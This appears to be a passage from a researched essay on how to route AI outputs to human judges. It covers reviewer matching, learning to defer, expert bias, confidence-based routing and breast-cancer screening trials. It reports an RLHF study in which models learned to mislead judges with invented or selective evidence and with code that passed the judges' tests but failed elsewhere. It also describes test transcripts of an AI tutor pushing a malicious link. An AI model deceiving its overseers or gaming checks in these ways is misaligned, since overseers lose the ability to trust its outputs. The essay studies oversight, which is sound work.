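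If people could tell immediately who knew the answer to each problem, they would send it straight to that person. Garicano's hierarchy is useful when finding the right person is difficult. The first level then filters the problems, so specialists spend less time on ones that others could solve.

The firm has to decide how much the first level should learn. Suppose each pharmacist in a hospital network checks one AI dosing recommendation an hour and refers some to a cardiologist, who spends six minutes on each. If pharmacists refer 20% of the recommendations, each uses 1.2 minutes of the cardiologist's time per hour, so one cardiologist can support 50 pharmacists. If they learn enough to refer only 10%, one cardiologist can support 100. The network then needs half as many cardiologists, but it has to train every pharmacist further, and each extra lesson covers a rarer problem than the last.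 The first level should learn more when training becomes cheaper, and learn less and ask more often when asking becomes cheaper.

AI changes this calculation because one system can work at any level. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). A basic AI that can work alone takes over routine work and shifts people towards solving the exceptions, while a more advanced one solves the exceptions and shifts people back towards routine work. The second arrangement is the reverse of what oversight needs, because the hardest cases go to the system that people are supposed to be checking. But Ide and Talamàs were studying output and wages, and a hospital could still choose to send the hardest cases to cardiologists even if an AI would be cheaper.

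Two features of Garicano's model fit oversight poorly. First, it assumes workers know when they can't solve a problem. A pharmacist who confidently approves a dangerous dose never refers it to someone else, and neither does an AI that is confidently wrong, so escalation works only as well as the signal that triggers it. Second, the model ranks people from common to rare knowledge, but a cardiologist and a statistician have different expertise, and neither ranks above the other. The most senior pharmacist still has to work out which of the two to call.

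### Matching judges by what they have written

Academic conferences face this matching problem on a large scale. Major AI conferences receive more than 10,000 papers at a time, and each paper needs reviewers who understand it. Organisers therefore use programs that compare the text of a submission with each reviewer's papers and produce a similarity score. The simplest programs give more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. Others use neural networks to turn each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers on related subjects get similar lists.

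For years, nobody had good public data on how well these scores work. For *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023), Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues collected some by asking 58 computer scientists to recall five to ten papers they had read in the past year, excluding their own. The participants rated their expertise to review each paper from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5, in quarter-point steps. The team also asked for some tricky cases, such as a paper about how information spreads through social networks, which a program might wrongly match with a specialist in information theory. The dataset contains 477 ratings of 463 papers.

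The test used pairs of papers for which the same person had rated their expertise, and checked whether a program gave the higher score to the paper that person was better qualified to review. On easy pairs, where the person rated their expertise at least 4 for one paper and at most 2 for the other, the programs chose wrongly 12% to 30% of the time. On hard pairs, where both ratings were at least 4 but differed, they were wrong 36% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The most elaborate program did best on easy pairs. On hard pairs, a simple word-weighting program with access to the full text of the papers had the lowest error rate, although the differences between programs were too small to be sure of.

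Even a 12% error rate on easy pairs is troubling, because each mistake would give the paper to someone who admits to being unqualified. The sample is narrow, because all the participants worked in computer science and about 40% were at Carnegie Mellon University. The expertise ratings were also self-reported, and nobody checked whether people who rated themselves higher wrote better reviews.

Programs have improved since. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MERIT* that a reviewer's work can overlap with a paper in ways that don't help them judge it. If a paper proposes a new training algorithm and tries it out on a standard test, a specialist in that test shares much of the paper's vocabulary but may be unable to judge the algorithm. *MERIT* uses a language model to list three to six kinds of expertise that a paper requires and mark one or two as essential. A second model learns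 to approve a reviewer only if their publications cover an essential kind and at least one other. A faster program trained on those decisions put 81.6% of the pairs in Stelmakh and colleagues' dataset in the right order, easy and hard together, compared with 71.9% for word weighting.

Simply asking a general-purpose language model works less well. On a separate dataset, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-Plus whether each reviewer was suitable. It approved 96% of those who had rated themselves suitable, but about half of all the reviewers it approved had not rated themselves suitable. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar weakness in astronomy, where researchers who apply for telescope time review one another's proposals. One of its two tests treats applicants as the experts on their own proposals. Stelmakh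 and colleagues had warned against this kind of test, because a program good at guessing who wrote a document may be worse at finding other people who can judge it. The second test avoids this problem by using reviewers' own ratings of their expertise on 4,350 assignments.

A router could compare an AI's report with the papers, past verdicts or case notes of possible judges. But the wording of a question may suggest the wrong field. In the dosing report, the question about missed visits is full of statistical terms like "missing data" and "dropout", so text matching would probably send it to the statistician, although it was the cardiologist who knew that the drug causes fainting. Similarity also measures only how close a judge is to the subject, and a specialist who works closely on the subject may have loyalties or habits of thought that make them a worse judge.

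### Verdicts the router never sees

Text matching needs no record of past verdicts, so a router can use it for a new judge. Learning to defer does need one, and because the router collects verdicts only from the judges it picks, it has little data on the others.

Suppose a hospital has a judge who is known to be right 80% of the time and hires another who is actually right 90% of the time. The router tries the newcomer on two questions, then uses whoever has the better record. The newcomer has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong, which would leave a record of 50% or worse, and the router would never send the newcomer another question. The doctors in Zollman's model abandoned a better drug in much the same way. Overrating a newcomer after a lucky start tends to correct itself, because the router keeps sending the newcomer questions and further errors bring the record down.

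The router can also misjudge the accuracy of the AI's own answers. In Saketos and colleagues' model, it learns whether an answer was right only if it deferred the question and an expert has finished reviewing it. If a few early reviews make the AI seem more reliable than it is, the router stops deferring that type of question, and no further reviews arrive to correct the estimate. To prevent this, their router assumes the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the evidence so far, so it defers more at the start and less as reviews accumulate. In their simulations, a router that relied on plain averages stopped deferring and never corrected its estimate. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers also can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

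Judges' error records can mislead even when every judge is busy. Under the better assignment in the two-judge example, A answers questions like question 2, B answers questions like question 1, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Their records are identical, although A is better at both kinds of question. A manager who looked only at these records might let A go, and errors on the hard questions would then rise from 10% to 40%.

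The usual remedy is to send some questions to judges who don't look like the best choice. This lowers accuracy somewhat now but allows better choices later. Workload limits already spread some questions this way. Wu and colleagues found that a router that never experimented on purpose did about as well as one that did, because the limits kept questions flowing to every judge. A router can also correct for uneven assignment by giving more weight to rare pairings of judge and question type, as DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm does, though this can't make up for pairings that never happen. If a judge has only a one-in-ten chance of getting a certain type of question, each of that judge's verdicts on it counts ten times.

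Each of these remedies also needs someone to find out afterwards whether a verdict was right. Wu and colleagues assume that the true answer arrives after every question, and Saketos and colleagues take the expert's answer to be true. For a new heart drug, the right dose may not be known for years, if ever. A router can instead give every judge the same test questions with known answers, as Bary and colleagues do with 140 skin lesions or 800 everyday images per expert. This provides some information even about judges the router would never have picked, but only on questions that someone has already answered.

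## Is the closest specialist the best judge?

Programs that match judges to questions based on the judges' own writing rely on the assumption that the person closest to a subject will judge it best. Two studies of research funding tested this assumption on human work. Reviewers closest to the subject were kinder in one study and harsher in the other, but both studies suggest that they saw more than their colleagues did.

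### Better informed, but partial

Committees of working scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which then funds them largely in order of score. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

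Good scientists attract more citations, so Li couldn't just compare applicants who had close reviewers with those who had none. But each committee has both temporary members and permanent ones, who serve four-year terms and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and they commonly publish it even if they get no money. Li therefore looked for papers by each applicant that matched the application's title and came out too soon for a grant to have affected them, and counted how often those papers were cited.

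Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Li quotes a reviewer describing how a neurotoxicologist might think in such a meeting: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". But committees were also over 50% better, on Li's measure, at picking out good work when the applicant was close to a permanent member. If they had treated these applicants like strangers, the research NIH funded would have been 2% to 3% worse, judging by later citations and publications.

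The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweigh the costs of bias. A summary from the American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a field-wide fashion would raise both the reviewers' scores and the later citations.

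Li's model of the committee shows why listening to a biased reviewer can make sense. The reviewer knows more about close applications but gets a private benefit, B, when one of them succeeds. The reviewer therefore recommends a close application whenever its expected quality is above U − B, where U is the value the committee could get by spending the money elsewhere. The committee should follow this advice when B is small and ignore it when B is above some threshold.

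The same reasoning applies to a hospital that is deciding whether to adopt treatment plans proposed by an AI. Suppose the quality of the plans is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the current treatment is worth 60. A specialist sees the quality of each plan exactly but favours the type of treatment it uses, and so recommends any plan above 60 − B. Averaged over all the plans, following this advice improves treatment by

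gain = 8 − B²/200 points.

The gain is 8 points without bias and still 6 points with a bias of 20. A small bias reduces the gain only slightly because it changes the verdict only on plans that are almost as good as the current treatment. Suppose a more distant judge has no bias, but half the time the quality they perceive is a random number, and they can't tell when. Knowing this, they recommend only plans that look better than 70, and the gain is 2.25 points. The close specialist is the better choice until their bias reaches about 34 points. Beyond 40, the hospital would do better to keep its current treatment than to follow the specialist.

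### Harsher at close range

Li had to work with committees that NIH had already put together, but Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, could assign judges at random. They helped run a real competition at an American medical school for ideas about endocrine disease, which drew 150 proposals. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, about a third of whom had published on such diseases, and gave each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. The judges worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

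Boudreau and colleagues measured distance by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own papers. Moving from the closest evaluator to the most distant raised the score by 1.1 points, or by about 0.9 points after allowing for how generous each evaluator was. This effect is large, since scores typically varied by 1.7 points after the researchers accounted for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

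Distant evaluators gave higher scores on average, and their scores were no more scattered. If distance merely made people less certain, the scores would have been more scattered but no higher. Rivalry is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have been strongest for proposals very close to an evaluator's own work, and the scores showed no sudden drop there. Boudreau and colleagues think that everyone can see a proposal's merits fairly easily, but only someone who knows the field can see many of its faults.

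The researchers had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't show that the harsher scores were more accurate. Their evidence is indirect. When they ranked the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone, each proposal moved by about 32 places on average. Some of that movement is noise, since a ranking based on few people is unstable. But when the researchers removed some of the noise, the two rankings differed even more on the best proposals, which suggests that the closest evaluators noticed something the others missed.

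Boudreau and colleagues suggest that close reviewers were harsher in their study and kinder in Li's partly because NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading and discuss it openly, which gives them more opportunity to favour people they know. An AI's report has no human author to favour, so its reviewers are more like the evaluators in the blind competition, though a cardiologist may still favour a report that relies on their own method. A report is also a finished analysis, unlike a grant proposal, so a close judge may be able to demonstrate a fault instead of just predicting one.

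If a router ignores distance, its choice of judge could determine which reports pass. If a hospital accepts reports that score at least 6, the same report might get 6.5 from a distant judge and 5.5 from a close one. Boudreau and colleagues propose correcting the scores for distance and for each evaluator's habits. They know of no such correction for unusual ideas. Close and distant evaluators alike gave the most novel proposals lower scores, so either may give a low score to an AI's proposal for an unfamiliar treatment.

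### How often specialists agree about AI work

Several groups of specialists have now graded AI work directly. In HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians decided whether an answer met a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. OpenAI summarised agreement differently and reported 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and its AI grader.

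Chance could account for much of the 77.5% agreement. The physicians approved 77% of the answers, and two people who each approved a random 77% would agree about 65% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas also checked whether physicians disagreed less when they judged cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. But the test was weak and could easily have missed a real one. HealthBench's data don't include physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases that physician had graded, and on average only 42% of a physician's cases fell in their most common category. Even a clear null result wouldn't have shown whether specialists are more accurate, since they could be right more often without agreeing more often.

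Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such problem. Where medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, about the same as when there was no uncertainty. So a router might reduce disagreement more by getting the judge the patient's records than by finding a judge with a closer specialty. Most of the disagreement would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Some of the rest may come from physicians who would answer differently if asked again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsy twice, and for one borderline diagnosis gave the same answer only 53% of the time.

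Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, studied a wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, supplied tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human professional's, without labels, and took over an hour on average for each comparison. A grade H is 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two experts is

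agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of grades. An expert who declares a tie thus half agrees with one who prefers the AI. The experts' agreement was 71%, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, or 56% if people picked each of the three grades equally often.

All of these judges were close to the work, but they often disagreed. They agreed less about stronger models, whose work was harder to tell apart from a professional's. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so experts comparing today's models with professionals may well agree even less.

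Agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy but no floor under it. When two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 22.5% of questions, they are wrong at least 11.25% of the time on average, which limits the HealthBench physicians to about 89% accuracy. The same reasoning gives the GDPval experts a ceiling of 85.5%, with half credit for ties. If two judges make independent errors and are each right with probability p, then

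agreement = p² + (1 − p)²,

and 71% agreement on yes-or-no questions would mean that each is right about 82% of the time. But the equation has a second solution, in which each is right only 18% of the time. If the judges share errors, even perfect agreement is possible when both are always wrong.

These calculations also assume that each question has one right answer. The GDPval experts considered style and layout as well as correctness, so two of them could disagree without either being wrong.

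### When a question crosses fields

In 2019 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne introduced the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. Levy holds that trespassers' confident verdicts are unreliable, and he extends the charge of trespassing to laypeople who try to rank experts. Trespassing is what philosophers call a "defeater", because learning that a verdict came from a trespasser removes the reason to rely on it.

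A rule against all trespassing would be impossible to follow, though, because many questions, including the dosing report's question about missed visits, need knowledge from more than one field. The statistician said that the method was sound if patients stayed away for reasons unrelated to the drug. If the statistician approved the analysis without that condition, he or she would be trespassing by judging the drug's effect on the heart. The cardiologist, who knows that the drug causes fainting, would also be trespassing by declaring that the missing patients make the recommended dose wrong, since that depends on how much their absence changes the result.

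Suppose 100 patients took the recommended dose, 20 of them missed the final visit, and 60 of the other 80 improved. The report gives a success rate of 75%. On a lower dose, all 100 patients attended and 68 improved, so the recommended dose looks better. But if none of the missing 20 improved, the recommended dose's real success rate is 60%. It is better than the lower dose only if more than 8 of the 20 improved. The statistician can work out that threshold, and the cardiologist can judge whether that many improvements are plausible among patients who may have stayed at home because they were fainting. Each needs to understand a little of the other's field but doesn't have to judge it.

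Trespassing is probably also less serious for a judge than for someone working out an answer from scratch. Levy notes that deciding between competing answers arguably takes less expertise, because the judge can start from whatever the rival experts agree on. This helps little if only one AI has written a report and nobody has disputed it.

### Judges who can't see enough

A judge in the right field can still be too far from the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains one model to predict people's ratings and then trains the AI to get high predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, the AI can raise its predicted ratings by producing more answers like them.

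Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about long stories, and 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the text. The other wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each one. The students could run the programs, but in a pilot study, similar judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program.

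After training, the judges approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the story answers and 14 points more of the programs, while correctness barely improved. Among story answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share the judges approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. Their approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained story model invented evidence or picked it selectively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' tests while failing on other inputs.

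Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the code and reported serious problems. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them to under 500, which in 86% to 88% of cases left the model without enough of the story to work out the answer. The model that predicted people's ratings never saw the story. Neither model could tell which answers were right, so training could reward little except sounding convincing.

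Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave the full text to both the model and its automated judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from seeing the text. Wen's team had replied that the limits were deliberate, since real judges often lack the time or information to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

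They didn't repeat the human judging, the other story experiment, or the programming experiment, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The correction doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it does change the lesson for choosing judges. Training failed when the automated judge didn't have the evidence and worked when it did, although having the evidence made it no more of a specialist. The students who checked the programs had studied the right subject, but ten minutes was too little for many of them to find the faults.

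### Choosing a near judge, a distant one or both

The case for the closest available specialist is strongest when the likely faults are technical and hard to see, and when the specialist has the full evidence and enough time to examine it. One such question is whether the drug's minor side effects are really minor for someone with a weak heart. As the hospital example showed, a specialist's mild preference for one type of treatment usually shouldn't disqualify them.

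A more distant judge makes sense when everyone close to the question has a large stake in it, for example if the only experts on the drug developed it or sell its competitor. It can also make sense when the close specialist has three minutes and the distant one has an afternoon, although none of these studies tested that trade-off. The replacement shouldn't be too distant. Even the evaluators furthest from a proposal in Boudreau and colleagues' competition were accomplished medical researchers, and the study included no laypeople. Its results might justify replacing a specialist in heart rhythm with one in heart failure, but not with a programmer.

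Two judges from different fields are worth the expense when the question crosses fields, like the one about missed visits. They can also help within a single field, because specialists with the same training may overlook the same faults. Suppose a close specialist misses 20% of serious faults. A second close specialist also misses 20%, but half the time the two miss exactly the same faults, and the other half their misses are independent. Together they miss 12%. If the second judge were instead a more distant one who misses 40% of faults, but independently of the first, the pair would miss only 8%. The distant judge is the better second choice as long as they miss fewer than 60% of faults.

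This calculation leaves out false alarms. A distant judge who raises many mistaken objections would use up time the close specialist may need for other questions. The calculation also assumes that once one judge points out a fault, the other can recognise it. That is reasonable for a programming error that anyone can reproduce, but less so for a doubt about whether a side effect matters.

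## Can an AI's confidence decide when to ask a human?

An AI produces far more answers than specialists can check, so before a router chooses between a near judge and a distant one, it has to decide whether to ask anyone. In confidence-based routing, the router accepts the AI's answer if the AI's confidence is above a threshold and asks people otherwise. This is simpler than most learning-to-defer methods because the decision depends only on the AI's confidence, not on who is available to judge.

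The rule can change the result only on the questions that go to people, so

combined accuracy = A + s × (h − a),

where A is the AI's accuracy on all the questions, s is the share that the router sends to people, and h and a are the people's accuracy and the AI's accuracy on that share. Routing helps only if h is greater than a, which usually depends on two conditions. The AI's confidence has to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time and answers given with 60% confidence about 60% of the time. People's errors also have to differ from the AI's. If people struggle with the same questions as the AI, the router gains nothing by asking them.

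### Checking facts one sentence at a time

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence to provide the reference answers.

The AI judge was a Gemini model that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The judge's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. The human judges were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants.

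The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The average person was right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%. With the threshold at 0.62, the router sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The formula then gives

87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%,

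which is the combined accuracy that Jain and colleagues report. People were worse than the AI overall but still improved the result, because their accuracy held up better on the hard sentences. From the reported figures, the AI must have been right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the people on about 82%. The AI's accuracy was therefore 32 points lower on the routed sentences, and the people's only 11 points lower.

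Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure chance.

A more serious limit is that the AI was sometimes confidently wrong. It made about 236 mistakes, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences above the confidence threshold, which the router never sent to anyone. Even if people had judged all 280 routed sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

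### Showing people the evidence without the verdict

The AI's research might still help people on sentences where its verdicts are worse than theirs. To test this, Jain and colleagues showed nine groups different parts of the AI's output and showed a tenth group none of it. Only one version clearly helped. It included the search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, and it raised the average person's accuracy on the routed sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%.

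With only the search results and quotations, people improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did no worse on the others. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, and seems to have ignored both, perhaps because there was so much to read.

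The team then collected more ratings with the search results and quotations, and again took a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. By then, the average unassisted person was right on 74.1% of the routed sentences, almost as often as the average assisted person in the round that produced the 91.3%. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Combined accuracy was 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the routed sentences to 70.0%. A hospital that used this method would have to keep testing whether the assistance helped its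 staff.

### A wider range of questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a broader study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues that Rishub Jain also directed, was published in May 2026 and found much less benefit. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialised knowledge or reasoning, some required searching the web or reading long stories, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human judges were 420 people recruited through Prolific.

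Xu and colleagues left out one source of questions on which the AI was almost always right. They set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, a majority vote of the people on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain is about four questions, far too few to rule out chance.

On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong. A router that sent only those questions to people would have raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points over the AI alone, but the AI's confidence didn't distinguish them from the rest.

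An AI's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help decide which questions to send to a human. Suppose an AI reports 77% confidence on every question and is right 77% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Routing questions by confidence works only if confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

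Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the AI's confidence on the questions about suspicious behaviour, and all of them scored about 0.5. Recalibration can't fix this, because it adjusts the confidence values without adding information about which answers are wrong.

People's errors differed most from the AI's in two of the three sets of suspicious transcripts. In one of those two sets, people noticed manipulation that the AI missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. A router could perhaps use the type of threat instead of the AI's confidence to decide when to ask a person, though this pattern comes from only 100 transcripts.

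Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The average person's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

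The second kind, subtask delegation, applies the same routing rule to parts of a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into one.

This worked best when the subtasks could be answered separately. On questions that required several web searches, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the AI alone. On long stories, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 37.5% for unassisted people, but the AI alone scored the same, and it had answered nearly all of the subtasks itself. On 12 science questions from GPQA, which needed several pieces of expert knowledge at once, accuracy fell from 50% for unassisted people to 8%.

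All 17 final answers on the suspicious transcripts were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the split removed the oversight question before any person saw it. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour instead of the topic of conversation.

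### Why the two results differ

People did better than the AI where its confidence was low in the first study, but not in the second. The table gives the accuracy of majority votes by unassisted people.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all questions | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all questions | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence questions | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence questions | 71.3% | 35.2% |
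| Best combination without assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% |

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Most people can check a simple fact with a search engine, but few can solve a problem in organic chemistry. In the second study, the combination got four extra questions right, and three of them came from FACTS Search, whose questions people can answer by searching the web. Accuracy on FACTS Search rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in Jain and colleagues' study. Three questions are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that this kind of routing helps mainly on tasks that the available people can do.

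The confidence scores differed too. Jain and colleagues trained their AI for one task and measured how often its verdicts agreed over many runs. Xu and colleagues asked a general-purpose model how confident it was, then adjusted its stated confidence using questions with known answers. They also checked their thresholds on new questions, a stricter test.

Neither study tested a router that sends questions to specialists. Both recruited general online participants, some with experience of rating AI answers but none chosen for their knowledge of a field. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might change the results, particularly on the hardest academic questions. If specialists could answer 65% of the 122 low-confidence test questions correctly, sending them all of those questions would add about 3.5 points to the AI's accuracy, instead of 0.4. Nobody has measured the real figure, and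 it would depend on each question reaching the right specialist.

Better AI could further reduce the benefit of combining people and AI. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, and as an AI improves on the questions that are hard for it, the same people have less to add. Jain and colleagues therefore call the benefit a moving target, though they regard people as right by definition about their own preferences.

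Manifund's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm* describes a follow-up, planned for spring 2026, to Xu and colleagues' study. The follow-up aims to collect harmful-conversation tasks on which people and AI each score below 70%, and to improve the confidence scores and subtask delegation. Also in 2026, a group of researchers left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. They plan to spend the first six months combining people with AI to build better judges of AI behaviour, and later to work out how developers could use these judges in training and monitoring. They expect that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks.

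### Trained readers in medical screening

Medical imaging provides evidence about routing cases to trained judges. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; journal version 2023) presents a router called CoDoC. For each image, CoDoC uses only the score given by an existing diagnostic AI. It learns from past cases with known outcomes whether the AI or the clinicians were more reliable at each score, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they were more reliable.

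Few past cases involve cancer, which makes it hard to choose the range of scores that should go to clinicians. In the British breast-screening data, only 243 of the 12,169 cases used to fit the router involved cancer. Many ranges can fit so few cases equally well, and some fit only by chance. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates, so that each one also draws on cases with similar scores.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, using the original radiologists' decisions. British screening normally uses two readers, and sometimes a third opinion when they disagree. Compared with that system, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms while finding as many cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

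The team also tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them, but for the other two, no rule based on the AI's score could have made a significant improvement. So an AI's score may not be useful for deciding when to ask a human, even when the AI is a commercial product and the humans are clinicians.

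*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a more recent system for grading liver scarring that also chooses between an AI and a radiologist. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at recognising early scarring, so their errors differed in the way routing requires. The system reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

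CoDoC's results came from tests on old cases, so its decisions didn't affect any patient's care. The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, tested a different kind of routing on women attending screening. AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two.

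The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the AI-supported system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, without significantly more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (January 2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the usual system. The difference could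 be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not more than 20% worse.

Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual system. Both systems correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening.

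Unlike the router Jain and colleagues tested, MASAI's determines only whether a second radiologist reads a mammogram. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram, so a cancer that the AI confidently misses can still be found. The router's score also measures how likely cancer is, not how unsure the AI is about its answer. Second readings go to the women most likely to have cancer, whereas the usual system puts the same effort into everyone. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from this routing, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks.

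Screening suits this kind of router unusually well because every case raises the same question for the same type of specialist, and two years of follow-up reveal most of the mistakes. With the dosing report, the hospital could use the AI's low confidence about the missed visits to decide whether to ask someone, but not whom to ask.

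## What can specialists establish when none can judge the whole?

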